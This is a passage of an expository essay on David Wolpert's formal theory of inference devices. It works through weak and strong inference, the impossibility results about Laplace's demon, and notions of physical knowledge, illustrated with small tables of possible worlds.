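# When one system's inferences about another count as modelling it

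## Possible worlds, variables and inference devices

An inference device is a mathematical representation of any physical system that answers questions about the world, such as an astronomer using a telescope, a weather computer or a memory. David Wolpert, a computer scientist trained in physics, introduced the idea to work out what observation, prediction, memory and control have in common and what their limits are. His definitions also bear on the older, vaguer question of whether a system that answers questions about another correctly also models it.

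Someone asks a weather predictor at nine in the morning whether the sky over Greenwich will be cloudy at noon, and at eleven it correctly answers yes. One correct answer is weak evidence of anything, since a coin toss would be right half the time. Being right about noon on every day that anyone consults it would be better evidence, but a predictor could manage that by watching the sky thirty miles upwind. Such a predictor would be useless for working out what weather would follow from an invented starting condition, such as falling pressure, an east wind and frozen ground. To get that right for every starting condition, a predictor has to reproduce the whole relation between morning and noon. People would call both predictors good at weather, and might say that either has a model.

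Arguments about machine-learning systems have the same ambiguity. Researchers credit these systems with "world models" for reasons as different as accurate prediction and the structure of the systems' internal states. Wolpert's framework separates some of these achievements exactly, using only a set, some functions on it, and yes/no questions.

### Worlds, variables and probes

$U$ is the set of possible worlds. Each member $u$ is a complete history of the universe, across all of space and time, that is consistent with the assumed laws of physics and certain background facts. The actual history is one of them.

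Because $u$ is complete, it determines the value of every physical quantity. The state of the sky over Greenwich at noon on a given day is therefore a function that maps each world to "cloudy" or "clear". Wolpert (2017), in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, treats every physical variable as a function $\Gamma$ with domain $U$, and writes $\Gamma(U)$ for the set of values it can take. He requires at least two values, since there is nothing to infer about a quantity that is the same in every world.

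A variable sorts the worlds into cells, one cell for each value. This sorting is the partition that the variable induces:

$$\overline{\Gamma} = \{\, \{u \in U : \Gamma(u) = \gamma\} : \gamma \in \Gamma(U) \,\}$$

Noon temperature in Celsius and noon temperature in Fahrenheit are different functions, but they divide the possible worlds into the same cells, so Wolpert counts them as equivalent. One partition refines another when each cell of the first lies inside a cell of the second. The partition by exact temperature refines the partition by whether it is above freezing, because the exact temperature determines whether it is above freezing, but not vice versa.

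Devices in the theory give only yes/no answers, so a variable with many values has to come apart into yes/no questions. These are the probes. For each value $\gamma$ there is one probe, which corresponds to the question "does the variable have this value?":

$$\delta_\gamma(\Gamma(u)) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \Gamma(u) = \gamma \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In *Physical limits of inference*, Wolpert (2007) gives the example of an instrument that displays whole numbers from 0 to 1000. Someone who reads it gets answers to 1,001 such questions at once. Probes are a clumsy way to report a number, but they allow any device to be compared with any variable without first making their formats match. Using 1 and −1 instead of the more usual 1 and 0 is also useful, because the product of the device's answer and the probe is then 1 when the answer is right and −1 when it is wrong.

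### Setup and conclusion

An inference device over $U$ is a pair of functions on $U$, the setup $X$ and the conclusion $Y$. The setup $X(u)$ is the device's starting state in world $u$: the position of its dials, the program in its memory, any data it holds, and the question it has to answer. The conclusion $Y(u)$ is its answer in that world, 1 for yes and −1 for no. The only condition is that each answer occurs in at least one world.

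A simplified version of the Greenwich predictor, in which $U$ has four members, illustrates all the parts. Suppose that low pressure at dawn always brings cloud at noon and high pressure always brings a clear sky. The predictor reads its own barometer, so only the question remains to be set.

| World | Pressure at dawn | Setup $X$ (question) | Conclusion $Y$ | Sky at noon $\Gamma$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
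| a | low | "cloudy?" | 1 | cloudy |
| b | low | "clear?" | −1 | cloudy |
| c | high | "cloudy?" | −1 | clear |
| d | high | "clear?" | 1 | clear |

The sky divides the worlds into {a, b} and {c, d}, the setup divides them into {a, c} and {b, d}, and the conclusion divides them into {a, d} and {b, c}. Someone who asks the predictor "cloudy?" is in world a or c but doesn't know which. In both worlds the conclusion equals the probe for cloud, so the answer must be right. The same holds for "clear?" in b and d.

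If the operator typed in the pressure by hand, the pressure would become part of the setup, $X$ would take four values instead of two, and the setup alone would determine the answer. Wolpert's *On the computational capabilities of physical systems part I* allows both arrangements, since the input to a computer may contain the relevant facts or only a pointer to where the computer should look for them.

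Almost anything qualifies as a device. If $X$ is the phase of the moon on a certain date and $Y$ is the result of a certain coin toss, then $(X, Y)$ satisfies the definition as long as the coin lands heads in some worlds and tails in others. The device doesn't have to be a compact object either. Wolpert points out that the setup and conclusion could depend on every degree of freedom in the universe. The substantive conditions all concern the relation between the device and the variable it is supposed to be about.

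Wolpert had good reason to assume so little, because he wanted to prove impossibility results. A proof that no device of a very general kind can do something also covers every more elaborate kind. This generality is a drawback for anyone who wants to credit a system with a model, because meeting an undemanding definition is only weak evidence that the system has one.

### Observation and prediction

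Scientific American's *Within Any Possible Universe, No Intellect Can Ever Know It All* gives an example of observation that fits the shared definition. You will stand on a set of digital scales at noon tomorrow, and the variable is your mass at noon. Shortly before noon, you switch the scales on and choose a question, such as "is it 70 kilograms?" The state of the scales and the question in your head together make up the setup. At noon you step on, and a minute later you read the display and answer yes or no. That answer is the conclusion. If you can observe your mass this way, then for each value the mass might have, there is a setup such that in every world of $U$ with that setup, you answer yes exactly when your mass has that value.

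In the Greenwich forecast, the variable is the sky at noon. The setup at nine consists of the question, the program and whatever data the computer holds. The conclusion is the answer at eleven. If the computer can predict the sky, then for each state the sky might be in, there is a setup such that, in every world of $U$ with that setup, the answer is yes exactly when the sky is in that state. This is the same condition as before, except for the name of the variable.

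The scales give their answer after noon and the computer gives its answer before, but the definition covers both because $X$, $Y$ and $\Gamma$ are functions of whole histories and the condition connecting them includes no clock times. The two cases also typically differ in whether the setup fixes the answer. Switching on the scales leaves the answer open, because it has to depend on what then steps onto them, whereas a computer that starts with a program and all its data may already have its answer fixed. In the language of partitions, the setup of such a computer refines its conclusion, which the definition also allows.

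Memory counts as inference because the definition ignores the order of events. A recording apparatus can answer a question today about the value a variable had last week, and Wolpert loosely describes memory as a prediction about the past from present data. Control also requires the device to set the variable's value, as a thermostat's setting determines the temperature of a room. Under Wolpert's definition, a device controls a variable only if it can force each probe to come out either way while its own conclusion correctly registers the result. Forcing a value without registering it counts only as "semi-control". A device that controls a variable therefore also infers it.

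The boundary between the device and its user is a matter of choice. Wolpert usually includes the scientist in the device, because on his account observation requires the ability to answer questions. Suppose a camera films a tree falling in a forest, but the footage is scrambled by a code that the scientist cannot break. Playing the footage then does not count as observing the fall, however tightly the recording and the fall correlate. The device doesn't have to include a person, though. In a variant of the same example, the hardware alone answers a question built into its configuration, with a single bit as its output.

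### What the set of possible worlds takes for granted

Every guarantee in the theory has the form "in all worlds of $U$ with this setup, the answer is right". Whether a guarantee holds therefore depends on which worlds are in $U$, and the laws of physics only partly determine that. In his example of observation, Wolpert lists conditions that each history must meet. The observer is alive and of sound mind from the moment she takes up the question until she answers it, and the thing she observes exists at the relevant time. She takes up one of the questions, makes the observation, uses it to answer, and believes her answer. These conditions do not require her answer to be correct. Her claim to be able to observe is the additional claim that her answer is correct in every history that meets them.

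Histories in which she faints, or in which the instrument was never built, are physically possible, but they lie outside $U$ and do not count against her. Wolpert makes the same point about Bob, who knows the colour of the sky over Greenwich. Some physically possible histories lack Bob or Greenwich, and it makes no sense to ask whether Bob knows the colour in those. The choice of $U$ already reflects any prior knowledge a claim relies on.

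Whether any setup guarantees the right answer depends on which worlds the table includes. A fifth world could be added to the four in which the dawn pressure is low, the question is "cloudy?", the predictor answers yes, as it always does at low pressure, and the noon sky is clear. The machine is unchanged, but no setup now guarantees the right answer about cloud, because "cloudy?" fails in the new world and "clear?" gives the wrong answer about cloud in b and d.

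Conversely, restricting $U$ can make guessing count as inference. Suppose someone tosses a coin each morning and announces cloud for heads and clear sky for tails. If we remove from $U$ every world in which the coin was wrong, this person becomes a flawless forecaster. Wolpert's requirement that variables and conclusions take at least two values rules out only the most trivial cases. No formal condition excludes the rest, so anyone who claims that a device infers a variable should state which worlds are in $U$ and why. Two people may agree entirely about a device but disagree about whether it infers a variable because they have different sets of worlds in mind.

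### A device inside the world it answers about

In Wolpert's theory, the device and its subject are functions on the same set. The device's dials and memory chips, and the brain of the person who reads its screen, are made of matter, so a complete history of the universe includes their states along with the state of the sky. Wolpert calls this embedding of the device in the universe the crucial property underlying his results.

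One consequence is that asking an embedded device a question is itself an event in the history the question is about. This is why setting the device in the table narrowed down which world was the actual one. The other consequence is that the device's answer becomes one more fact that someone can ask about. Scientific American illustrates this with Pierre-Simon Laplace's demon, an imaginary intellect that knows all the laws and the position and velocity of every particle. If someone asks the demon whether its answer to this very question will be something other than "yes", both "yes" and "no" would be false, so it cannot answer correctly however much it knows or can compute.

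The computer scientist Scott Aaronson told the magazine that such constraints "always seemed pretty obvious to me", though he allowed that spelling out the assumptions is often useful. He may well be right about the demon, but the definitions are still useful for stating exactly what a device has succeeded at.

### From physical computers to three standards of success

Wolpert developed these definitions in stages. Two manuscripts from 2000 led to publication in 2001. The first, *On the computational capabilities of physical systems part I*, already described computation using partitions of the set of possible histories, but its central object was a "physical computer" whose output was a question and an answer. Its companion, *On the computational capabilities of physical systems part II*, drew parallels with the theory of Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer. *Physical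 limits of inference*, published in a journal in 2008, moved the question into the setup and reduced the output to one bit, which gave the inference device its present form. Wolpert's review chapter, *Theories of knowledge and theories of everything*, followed in 2018, and the longer paper on physical reality from the same period connected the devices with the logic of knowledge.

This work defines three ways for a device to succeed. A device weakly infers a variable if, for every probe of that variable, some setup guarantees the correct answer. It strongly infers an input-output mapping if, for every input and every probe of the output, some setup both fixes that input and guarantees the correct answer, as the predictor that can work from any morning does. When possible worlds have probabilities, the device's covariance accuracy gives a score rather than a guarantee. This score is the best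 expected agreement between answer and truth that any setup achieves for each probe, averaged over the probes.

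## Weak inference, or answering one question at a time

A device $(X, Y)$ weakly infers a variable $\Gamma$ if

$$\forall \gamma \in \Gamma(U)\;\; \exists x \in X(U)\;\; \forall u \in U:\quad X(u) = x \;\Rightarrow\; Y(u) = \delta_\gamma(\Gamma(u))$$

A device weakly infers a variable if, for every value the variable can take, there is a setup such that, in every world with that setup, the device correctly answers whether the variable has that value. The setup must occur in at least one world, so the guarantee is never empty.

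The order of the quantifiers matters. "For every value" comes first, so the device must be able to answer every question about the variable. Wolpert calls this a worst-case definition, because even if a malicious demon chooses the question, the scientist must be able to find a setup that guarantees the right answer. "There is a setup" comes second, so she may use a different setup for each question. She needs at least two, because the device gives only one answer in each world, and the right answer there is yes for the variable's actual value and no for the others. "In every world" comes last, so the chosen setup must always give the right answer. With "in some world" instead, a coin toss would satisfy the definition, because for any question there are worlds in which the coin is right.

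Wolpert illustrates the definition with three worlds and a variable whose values are 1 and 2:

| World | Setup $X$ | Conclusion $Y$ | Variable $\Gamma$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| b | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| c | 1 | −1 | 2 |

Setup 1 gives the correct answer to "is it 1?" in both worlds where it occurs, a and c. The variable is 1 in a, where the device answers yes, and 2 in c, where it answers no. Setup 1 gives the wrong answer to "is it 2?" in both worlds, but setup 2 gives the correct one. It occurs only in b, where the variable is 1 and the device answers no. The device weakly infers the variable because, for each value, some setup gives the correct answer.

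Under setup 1, the answer changes when the variable changes. Under setup 2, the answer is always "no", which is correct only because the setup rules out the value 2. No setup guarantees a correct answer to "is it 2?" when the variable is 2. The definition counts the answers under both setups equally as successes.

### No device infers its own conclusion

A device's conclusion $Y$ is a function on $U$ with two values, so it is a variable like any other, and it has two probes. The question "is the answer yes?" corresponds to $Y$ itself, and the device gets it right whatever it answers. The question "is the answer no?" corresponds to $-Y$, the negation probe. To infer its own conclusion, the device would need a setup $x$ such that

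$$X(u) = x \;\Rightarrow\; Y(u) = -Y(u)$$

If such a setup existed, some world would have it, and in that world $Y$ would equal $-Y$. This is impossible because $Y$ is either 1 or −1. So no such setup exists, and every device fails to infer at least one variable. Wolpert calls this the first Laplace's demon theorem.

The variable can depend on the device's answer without appearing to. Wolpert imagines a computer in a classical, deterministic universe that displays its answer at time $t$. The laws of physics carry all the possible states of the universe in which the display shows yes at $t$ forward to a set of states at some later time. The computer must say whether the universe will be outside that set at that later time. Because distinct states never merge in classical mechanics, the universe will be outside the set exactly when the display did not show yes. Neither extra running time nor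 a program that already contains the correct answer would help the computer. The theorem also holds if the computer answers after the event.

Wolpert argues that this problem remains even if a second demon handles the question that defeats the first and an overseer passes each question to the right demon. The demons and overseer together are also a device with its own conclusion, and the proof applies to that conclusion.

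### No two independent devices infer each other

A second device can sometimes infer the conclusion that the first cannot. The two cannot do this for each other, however, if their setups are independent. Wolpert calls two devices distinguishable if every setup of one can occur together with every setup of the other:

$$\forall x_1, x_2 \;\; \exists u \in U:\quad X_1(u) = x_1 \text{ and } X_2(u) = x_2$$

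Two observatories would meet this condition if how one staff configured its telescope did not limit what the other staff could do. One device infers another if it infers the other's conclusion.

Suppose that two distinguishable devices infer each other. Because the first infers the second, it has a setup $x_1$ for the question "is the second device's answer yes?", and in every world with that setup $Y_1 = Y_2$. Because the second infers the first, it has a setup $x_2$ for the question "is the first device's answer no?", and in every world with that setup $Y_2 = -Y_1$. The devices are distinguishable, so some world $u^*$ has both setups. In that world

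$$Y_1(u^*) = Y_2(u^*) = -Y_1(u^*)$$

which is impossible. Wolpert also tells this as a story about Bob and Alice. Someone asks Bob whether Alice is thinking "yes", and asks Alice whether Bob is not thinking "yes". However clever they are, they can't both be right.

Wolpert's grid of spinning particles makes the conflict visible. Each square of the grid holds a purple particle and a yellow one, and each particle's spin is up or down. The purple device's setup is the row and its conclusion is the purple spin, with up for yes. The yellow device's setup is the column and its conclusion is the yellow spin. Every row crosses every column, so the devices are distinguishable. A grid of four squares is enough:

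| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | purple up, yellow up | purple down, yellow down |
| Row 2 | purple up, yellow down | purple down, yellow up |

In row 1 the spins agree everywhere, so the purple spin correctly answers "is yellow up?". In row 2 they are opposite everywhere, so the purple spin correctly answers "is yellow down?". The purple device therefore infers the yellow one. For the yellow device to infer the purple one, it would need one column in which the spins always agree and another in which they are always opposite. But each column crosses both rows, so it contains one pair that agrees and one that doesn't. The same would be true of a grid of any size with two such rows. The yellow device therefore fails on both questions about purple. It does infer which row is the actual one, because in column 1 the yellow spin is up only in row 1, and in column 2 it is up only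 in row 2.

In any collection of mutually distinguishable devices, then, at most one can infer all the others. Independence is essential here. Two devices that share a single dial can infer each other:

| World | Shared setup | $Y_1$ | $Y_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| b | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| c | 2 | −1 | 1 |

The devices' conclusions agree when the dial is at 1 and are opposite when it is at 2, so either device can answer both questions about the other. Certainty is also essential, because once the worlds have probabilities, two distinguishable devices can come arbitrarily close to inferring each other.

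### What follows about Laplace's demon

Laplace claimed in 1814 that "nothing would be uncertain" for a hypothetical all-knowing intellect. Wolpert concludes that Laplace was wrong, but only "in a limited sense".

Wolpert's argument applies only if the demon is part of the universe. If the demon were outside it, its answers would not be events in any of the histories in $U$, so there would be no function $Y$ on $U$ to serve as the variable it cannot infer. Laplace does not place the intellect inside the universe in his passage. He also did not require it to answer every question with a yes or a no, whereas Wolpert's device must, because $Y$ is 1 or −1 in every world.

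The theorem says that for every device there is a variable which that device does not infer. Wolpert also proves that, if there are at least three worlds, for every variable there is some device that infers it, so no particular fact is beyond the reach of every device. A neighbour may easily predict the answer that the demon can't. The demon might also still infer every eclipse, election and earthquake, and Wolpert notes that we often care only about some specified set of variables.

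Several philosophers have tried to show that prediction can fail on ordinary questions as well as trick ones. The blog essay *Laplace's Demon* (2014) discusses a short argument by Josef Rukavicka, in which you ask the device whether you will watch television or listen to the radio this evening, then do whichever it did not predict. The essay objects that the device might not finish computing its prediction before the evening, and that in a deterministic world you may not be free to defy it. Neither objection applies to Wolpert's proof, because the variable there is the device's own answer, which arrives when the device answers and which nobody has to choose.

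Rukavicka's argument doesn't need free will either. In *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, the philosopher Ismael (2019) replaces the contrary person with a box that has a red light and a green one. If someone feeds it the prediction that it will flash green, it flashes red, and vice versa. Such a box could be built even if determinism is true. Wolpert's first theorem applies to the lights if the circuit is slightly cruder, so that a "yes" from the predictor switches on the red light and a "no" the green, whatever the question was. If this wiring holds in every world of $U$, the colour of the light divides the worlds exactly as $Y$ does. The predictor is then always right when asked whether the light will be red and always wrong when asked whether it will be green. So a device can fail to infer a variable as ordinary as the colour of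 a light, provided that the light is wired to the device.

Ismael then asks why determinism seemed to promise a perfect predictor. She answers that past events fix the future only if they are all the past events there are. For any list of earlier events in a Newtonian world, however long, the laws also allow a world with all those events and something further, whose forces change what happens next. A predictor inside the world could collect facts forever without establishing that its list was complete. Ismael's predictor fails because it lacks information, whereas Wolpert's fails on its special question even with the answer in its memory.

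Limits on knowledge of more ordinary quantities, such as position and momentum, seem to depend on the physical laws. *The View from Within* (Gonda, Fankhauser and De les Coves, 2026) studies observers made of classical particles in a deterministic toy theory, where they learn about an object only by physically interacting with it. An observer can learn at most half of the object's variables if its entire physical state serves as its record and it has only partial information about the initial state of the system it measures with. Observers in the model also face tighter limits when they predict than when they work out the past. Gonda and colleagues derive these results from a specific account of which interactions are possible. Wolpert's theorem assumes no laws, but it covers only variables that are tied to the device's own answer or to the answers of other devices.

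### A device that answers yes in one world

The result that some device infers any given variable sounds like good news for prediction. Wolpert's construction of such a device makes it less impressive. A later version of it, which he gives in a proof about countable sets of worlds, is the easiest to describe. The setup names the whole world, so that $X(u) = u$, and the conclusion is yes in exactly one world, $\bar{u}$, and no in all the others. With three worlds and three kinds of weather it looks like this:

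| World | Setup $X$ | Conclusion $Y$ | Weather $\Gamma$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | a | 1 | rain |
| b | b | −1 | cloud |
| c | c | −1 | clear |

For "will it rain?", setup a works because the device answers yes and it rains. For "will it be cloudy?", setup c works because the device answers no and the sky is clear. For "will it be clear?", setup b works because the device answers no and it is cloudy. The device therefore weakly infers the weather. It could be built as a three-way switch with a lamp that lights in one position.

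The same trick works for every variable with three or more values. Let $\gamma_0$ be the variable's value in $\bar{u}$. For the question "is it $\gamma_0$?", setup $\bar{u}$ gives a correct yes. For any other value $\gamma'$, pick a third value, different from both $\gamma_0$ and $\gamma'$, and a world $u'$ where the variable has it. This world cannot be $\bar{u}$, so the device answers no there, which is the right answer to "is it $\gamma'$?". (Wolpert's printed proof requires only a world where the variable isn't $\gamma'$, which $\bar{u}$ itself satisfies. Using a third value guarantees a world other than $\bar{u}$.) The construction doesn't depend on which variable is chosen, so the same device infers the weather, the price of tin and every other variable with at least three values.

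It also infers almost every variable with two values. Suppose the variable has the same value in $\bar{u}$ and some other world $u'$. With setup $\bar{u}$, the device correctly answers yes to whether the variable has that value, and with setup $u'$, it correctly answers no to whether the variable has the other one. The only exception is a variable that has one value in $\bar{u}$ and the other value everywhere else, which is the device's own conclusion, apart from how the values are labelled. Every device fails to infer its own conclusion, so none can infer more variables than this one, which makes a lamp that lights in a single possible world the best possible predictor by the standard of weak inference.

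The problem is clearly the second quantifier, "there is a setup". It allows the scientist to choose the setup after she hears the question, and places no condition on what else that setup settles. Here the setup settles everything, so "in every world with that setup" covers only one world, and the guarantee amounts to being right once. Requiring each setup to occur in several worlds wouldn't help. We could split each world in two according to the result of an irrelevant coin toss, leave the coin out of the setup, and the device would still pass. The trouble is that the setup fixes the value of the variable, and the scientist may look for a setup that makes the device's stock answer true. To find out whether it will be clear, she uses a setup that occurs only when it is cloudy, but if she could really do that, she would be choosing the weather rather than predicting it.

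A device can also pass without any such setup. Go back to Ismael's box in its original form, which responds to the predicted colour. A prediction of green makes it flash red, whether the prediction came as a "yes" to "green?" or as a "no" to "red?". If the predictor always feeds its prediction to the box, there are four possibilities:

| World | Question in the setup | Conclusion $Y$ | Colour predicted | Colour flashed |
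|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | "green?" | 1 | green | red |
| b | "green?" | −1 | red | green |
| c | "red?" | 1 | red | green |
| d | "red?" | −1 | green | red |

The predictor is wrong in every world, yet it weakly infers the colour of the flash. In c and d, where the question is "red?", the answer is yes exactly when the box flashes green, so this setup guarantees a correct answer to "is it green?". In the same way, the setup with the question "green?" guarantees a correct answer to "is it red?". No setup here fixes the colour, and the answers do vary with it, but each is correct only as an answer to the other question.

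### What the definition leaves out

In an appendix to *Physical limits of inference*, Wolpert lists things that one might expect inference to involve but that his definition omits. The question in a device's setup can differ from the one the device is credited with answering. A scientist may misread her instrument, so long as the instrument errs in a way that cancels her mistake. The device need not know which task it has, and nobody has to be able to act on its conclusion or test it. Nor must the device be able to give a correct yes for each value. A correct no is enough, and the lamp example depends on this.

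A device may also infer a variable and yet fail on a coarser version of it. The lamp, for example, infers whether there will be rain, cloud or a clear sky, but not whether the day will be dry. In world a its answer is yes and it rains, and in worlds b and c its answer is no and the day is dry, so it is wrong about dryness under every setup.

Speaking very colloquially, Wolpert summarizes weak inference as a necessary condition for a device to "know" the value of a variable. That is enough for his theorems, because a device that cannot even weakly infer its own conclusion cannot infer it in any more demanding sense. But weak inference is not enough to show that a device does "know" the value, because the lamp meets that condition too. Showing this requires a further condition, such as one that ties the answer to the question actually being asked.

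Weak inference is also not transitive, which limits what it can tell us about models. The devices with the shared dial infer each other, so transitivity would require each of them to infer itself, which is impossible. To see why transitivity fails, suppose an assistant infers a forecaster's answers, and the forecaster infers the weather. The assistant's setup guarantees agreement with the forecaster, but in some worlds with that setup she may be answering a different question, or may be in a state where her answers are unreliable. In those worlds, knowing what she will answer is no guide to the weather.

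Weak inference also concerns one variable at a time, not the relation between two. Take the Greenwich predictor again, with low pressure at dawn bringing cloud and high pressure a clear sky, and let the operator type in the pressure along with the question. Suppose the program ignores the pressure and always forecasts cloud. A setup that combines low pressure with either question guarantees a correct answer: yes to "cloudy?" and no to "clear?". The predictor therefore weakly infers the noon sky, although it is wrong whenever the pressure is high and contains nothing that relates morning to noon. Wolpert warns that inference covers an assumption only when some setup makes it true, so it is not a way of computing what would follow from any assumption one likes. Unlike strong inference, weak inference does not require the device to be right about every assumption that a setup can make true.

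## Correct answers, the question asked, and knowledge

A predictor can be wrong in every world and still weakly infer a variable, as long as each of its answers would have been right for a different question. Strong inference, which covers a whole input-output mapping, has the same gap. For each input and each question about the output, some setup has to fix that input and guarantee the right answer, but it doesn't have to pose the question. Suppose that the operator of the Greenwich predictor types in the true dawn pressure along with a question, and that a crossed wire reverses every answer:

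| World | Pressure typed in | Question typed in | Conclusion $Y$ | Sky at noon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | low | "cloudy?" | −1 | cloudy |
| b | low | "clear?" | 1 | cloudy |
| c | high | "cloudy?" | 1 | clear |
| d | high | "clear?" | −1 | clear |

All four answers are wrong, but the predictor still strongly infers the mapping from morning pressure to noon sky. When the input is low pressure and the probe is "is it cloudy?", the setup in world b fixes the pressure at low, and the answer there is yes. That is correct for the probe, even though the operator typed "clear?". The other three combinations of input and probe work the same way.

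This credit isn't absurd, since anyone who knew about the crossed wire could get perfect forecasts from the machine. But the credit is for what an informed user could do with the machine, and it doesn't show that the machine answers the questions people ask it.

### The question function

In *Physical limits of inference*, Wolpert adds a third function, $Q$, which assigns to each world the question the device is answering there. A question is a function on $U$, equal to 1 where the true answer is yes and −1 where it is no. So $[Q(u)](u)$ is the true answer, in world $u$, to the question the device is answering there. The triple $(X, Y, Q)$ is a self-aware device if it answers each of its questions yes in some world and no in another.

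The definition of a "self-aware device" requires less than the name suggests. A computer and the scientist who programs it together form one, even if the question exists only in the scientist's mind.

A variable is intelligible to a self-aware device if every probe of the variable is among the device's questions, so that the device can at least ask about each value. The device is infallible if

$$\forall u \in U:\quad Y(u) = [Q(u)](u)$$

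If $Q$ is the question the operator types, the predictor with the crossed wire violates this condition in all four worlds. The program that always forecasts cloud violates it whenever the pressure is high.

The lamp that lights in a single world cannot even be a self-aware device. It would have to answer yes to each of two questions in some world, but it answers yes in only one. Splitting the lit world in two by an irrelevant coin toss would add a second yes. The lamp would still not be infallible, because it rains in both halves and "is it cloudy?" would never get a true yes.

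Infallibility alone doesn't guarantee weak inference, because there may be no way to make the device ask a given question. Wolpert therefore also assumes that the device semi-controls its question, meaning that for each question, some setup forces the device to ask it. An infallible device that semi-controls its question weakly infers every variable intelligible to it. In the proof, intelligibility ensures that the probe is among the device's questions, semi-control ensures that some setup makes the device ask it, and infallibility ensures that the answer is correct.

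In an appendix, Wolpert mentions two lighter additions to weak inference that suit narrower purposes, but neither excludes the lamp in every case. The first requires the device to infer the pair $(\Gamma, X)$, so that it also registers its own setup. The lamp's setup specifies the whole world, so with three or more worlds this pair has at least three values, and the lamp infers every variable with at least three values. The second requires correct answers to questions that lump values together, such as "is it either cloudy or clear?". The lamp fails this test if there is only one rainy world, but passes if there is a second rainy world in which the lamp is off, because the setup for that world gives a correct no.

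Making the question part of the device adds another limit on how much two devices can find out about each other. A device with $n$ questions, each with two possible answers, has $2n$ states of asking and answering, so another device needs at least $2n$ questions to ask about each of them. The second device then has at least $4n$ such states, too many for the first to ask about. So no two self-aware devices with finitely many questions are intelligible to each other in this full sense, and no such device is intelligible to itself. Unlike the theorem about mutual weak inference, this result doesn't require independent setups. The obstacle also arises before any question is answered, because at least one of the devices is unable to pose some of the questions about the other.

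### Fixing the input and the question together

Infallibility is a severe standard, because a single wrong answer in a single world is enough to break it. A predictor with a "draft" switch that makes it hurry and blunder would fail, however good it was with the switch off. A more forgiving condition keeps the form of strong inference, with an input variable $S$ and an output variable $T$, and adds the question to what the setup has to fix:

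$$\forall s\;\; \forall \gamma\;\; \exists x\;\; \forall u:\quad X(u) = x \;\Rightarrow\; S(u) = s,\;\; Q(u) = \delta_\gamma(T) \text{ and } Y(u) = \delta_\gamma(T(u))$$

For every input and every probe of the output, some setup fixes that input, poses that probe and guarantees the right answer. Without the clause about $Q$, which requires the setup to pose that probe, this condition is strong inference. The full combination is new here and Wolpert does not define it, but it is close to his work. In his terms, one device strongly infers another if it strongly infers the mapping from the other's setup to the other's conclusion. He proves that an infallible device strongly infers a second device if the second's conclusion is intelligible to the first and the first can force every combination of its own question and the second's setup. In the proof, he chooses a setup of the first device that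 fixes both its question and the second device's setup.

The predictor with the crossed wire fails the new condition because typing "cloudy?" always gets the wrong answer about cloud. The predictor with the draft switch passes, since for every pressure and every question there is a setup with the switch off.

A test that fixed the question but not the input would be too lenient. The program that always forecasts cloud would pass, because the operator could choose low pressure whichever question she asked. It would fail only if someone else chose the pressure.

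### Physical knowledge

Wolpert later strengthened weak inference in another way, because the original definition allows devices that never have to say yes. For example, someone could weakly infer the colour of the sky by always finding a setup in which he correctly says what colour it is not, but it would be strange to say that he knows the sky is blue.

Physical knowledge concerns one value $\gamma$ of a variable and a set $W$ of worlds. A device knows that $\Gamma = \gamma$ over $W$ if there is a function $\xi$ that assigns a setup to each value of the variable and meets three conditions:

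1. For every value $\gamma'$, in every world of $U$ with the setup $\xi(\gamma')$, the device's answer is correct for the probe "is it $\gamma'$?".
2. Some world in $W$ has the setup $\xi(\gamma)$, and the answer is yes in all such worlds.
3. For every other value $\gamma'$, some world in $W$ has the setup $\xi(\gamma')$, and the answer is no in all such worlds.

The first condition, weak inference, covers all of $U$. The user of a device cannot tell beforehand whether the actual world is in $W$, so a guarantee that held only inside $W$ would be useless to her.

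Wolpert illustrates the definition with Bob, who knows that the sky over Greenwich is blue. $W$ contains the worlds in which the sky there is blue and cloudless and the sun is less than 15 degrees above the horizon. The setup is the colour Bob asks himself about, and the conclusion is his answer. Condition 2 means that Bob asks whether the sky is blue in at least one world in $W$, and answers yes in every world in $W$ where he asks this. Condition 3 means that he could have asked about green or red under the same sky, and would then have answered no. Bob asks only one question in each world, so the definition needs a set of worlds to cover the questions he didn't ask.

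Wolpert lists only these requirements about $W$ when he spells out what Bob must do. A man who thinks that skies are always blue would also meet them under a blue sky, since he says yes to "blue?" and no to "green?". Condition 1 excludes him because he would give the same answers under a red sky.

The lamp, however, gets in. Here it is with two rainy worlds:

| World | Setup $X$ | Conclusion $Y$ | Weather $\Gamma$ |
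|---|---|---|---|
| a | a | 1 | rain |
| b | b | −1 | rain |
| c | c | −1 | cloud |
| d | d | −1 | clear |

Let $W$ be the rainy worlds, a and b. Assign setup a to "is it raining?" and setup b to both "is it cloudy?" and "is it clear?". The lamp gives a correct yes in a and a correct no in b, so it knows over $W$ that it is raining. It can't know over any set of worlds that it is cloudy or that it is clear, because that would take a true yes to the matching question, and the lamp answers yes only when it rains.

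So a device that knows one value of a variable may be useless for all the others. To say that it knows the variable, we should require it to know each value over the worlds in which the variable has that value. The variable is then constant over each set $W$, so whatever the device knows about it is true. Wolpert allows the variable to change within $W$, so as to include devices that control it, but then a device can know two contradictory things.

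Even when a system knows every value, its answers need not match the questions asked, because $\xi$ may assign any setup to any value. The predictor with the crossed wire knows that it is cloudy over worlds a and b of its table. If $\xi$ assigns the setup in b, where the operator typed "clear?", to the probe for cloud, and the setup in a to the probe for a clear sky, the first setup gives a yes and the second a no, both correct for their assigned probes. Similarly, the predictor knows that the sky is clear over c and d. The question function fixes this too. If the setup assigned to a value has to pose the question about that value, the predictor with the crossed wire knows nothing about the sky, and the program that always forecasts cloud knows the state of the sky only when it is cloudy.

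The conditions still allow a different $\xi$ for each value. Suppose a program takes an exact barometer reading and is right for one low reading and one high reading but wrong for all the rest. By these conditions, it knows that the sky is cloudy when the setup includes the low reading, and that the sky is clear when the setup includes the high one. We could require a single $\xi$ for all the values, which amounts to weak inference through setups that each leave every value of the variable possible. We could then no longer pick a setup that makes a stock answer true. This requirement suits a predictor that reads its own barometer, where the setup "cloudy?" has to work on both cloudy and clear days. It is too strict for a computer that works from typed data, because the data already determine the weather, so no setup leaves both cloudy and clear possible. A better test for such a computer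 is strong inference with the question fixed, which checks every reading.

### The rock on the moon

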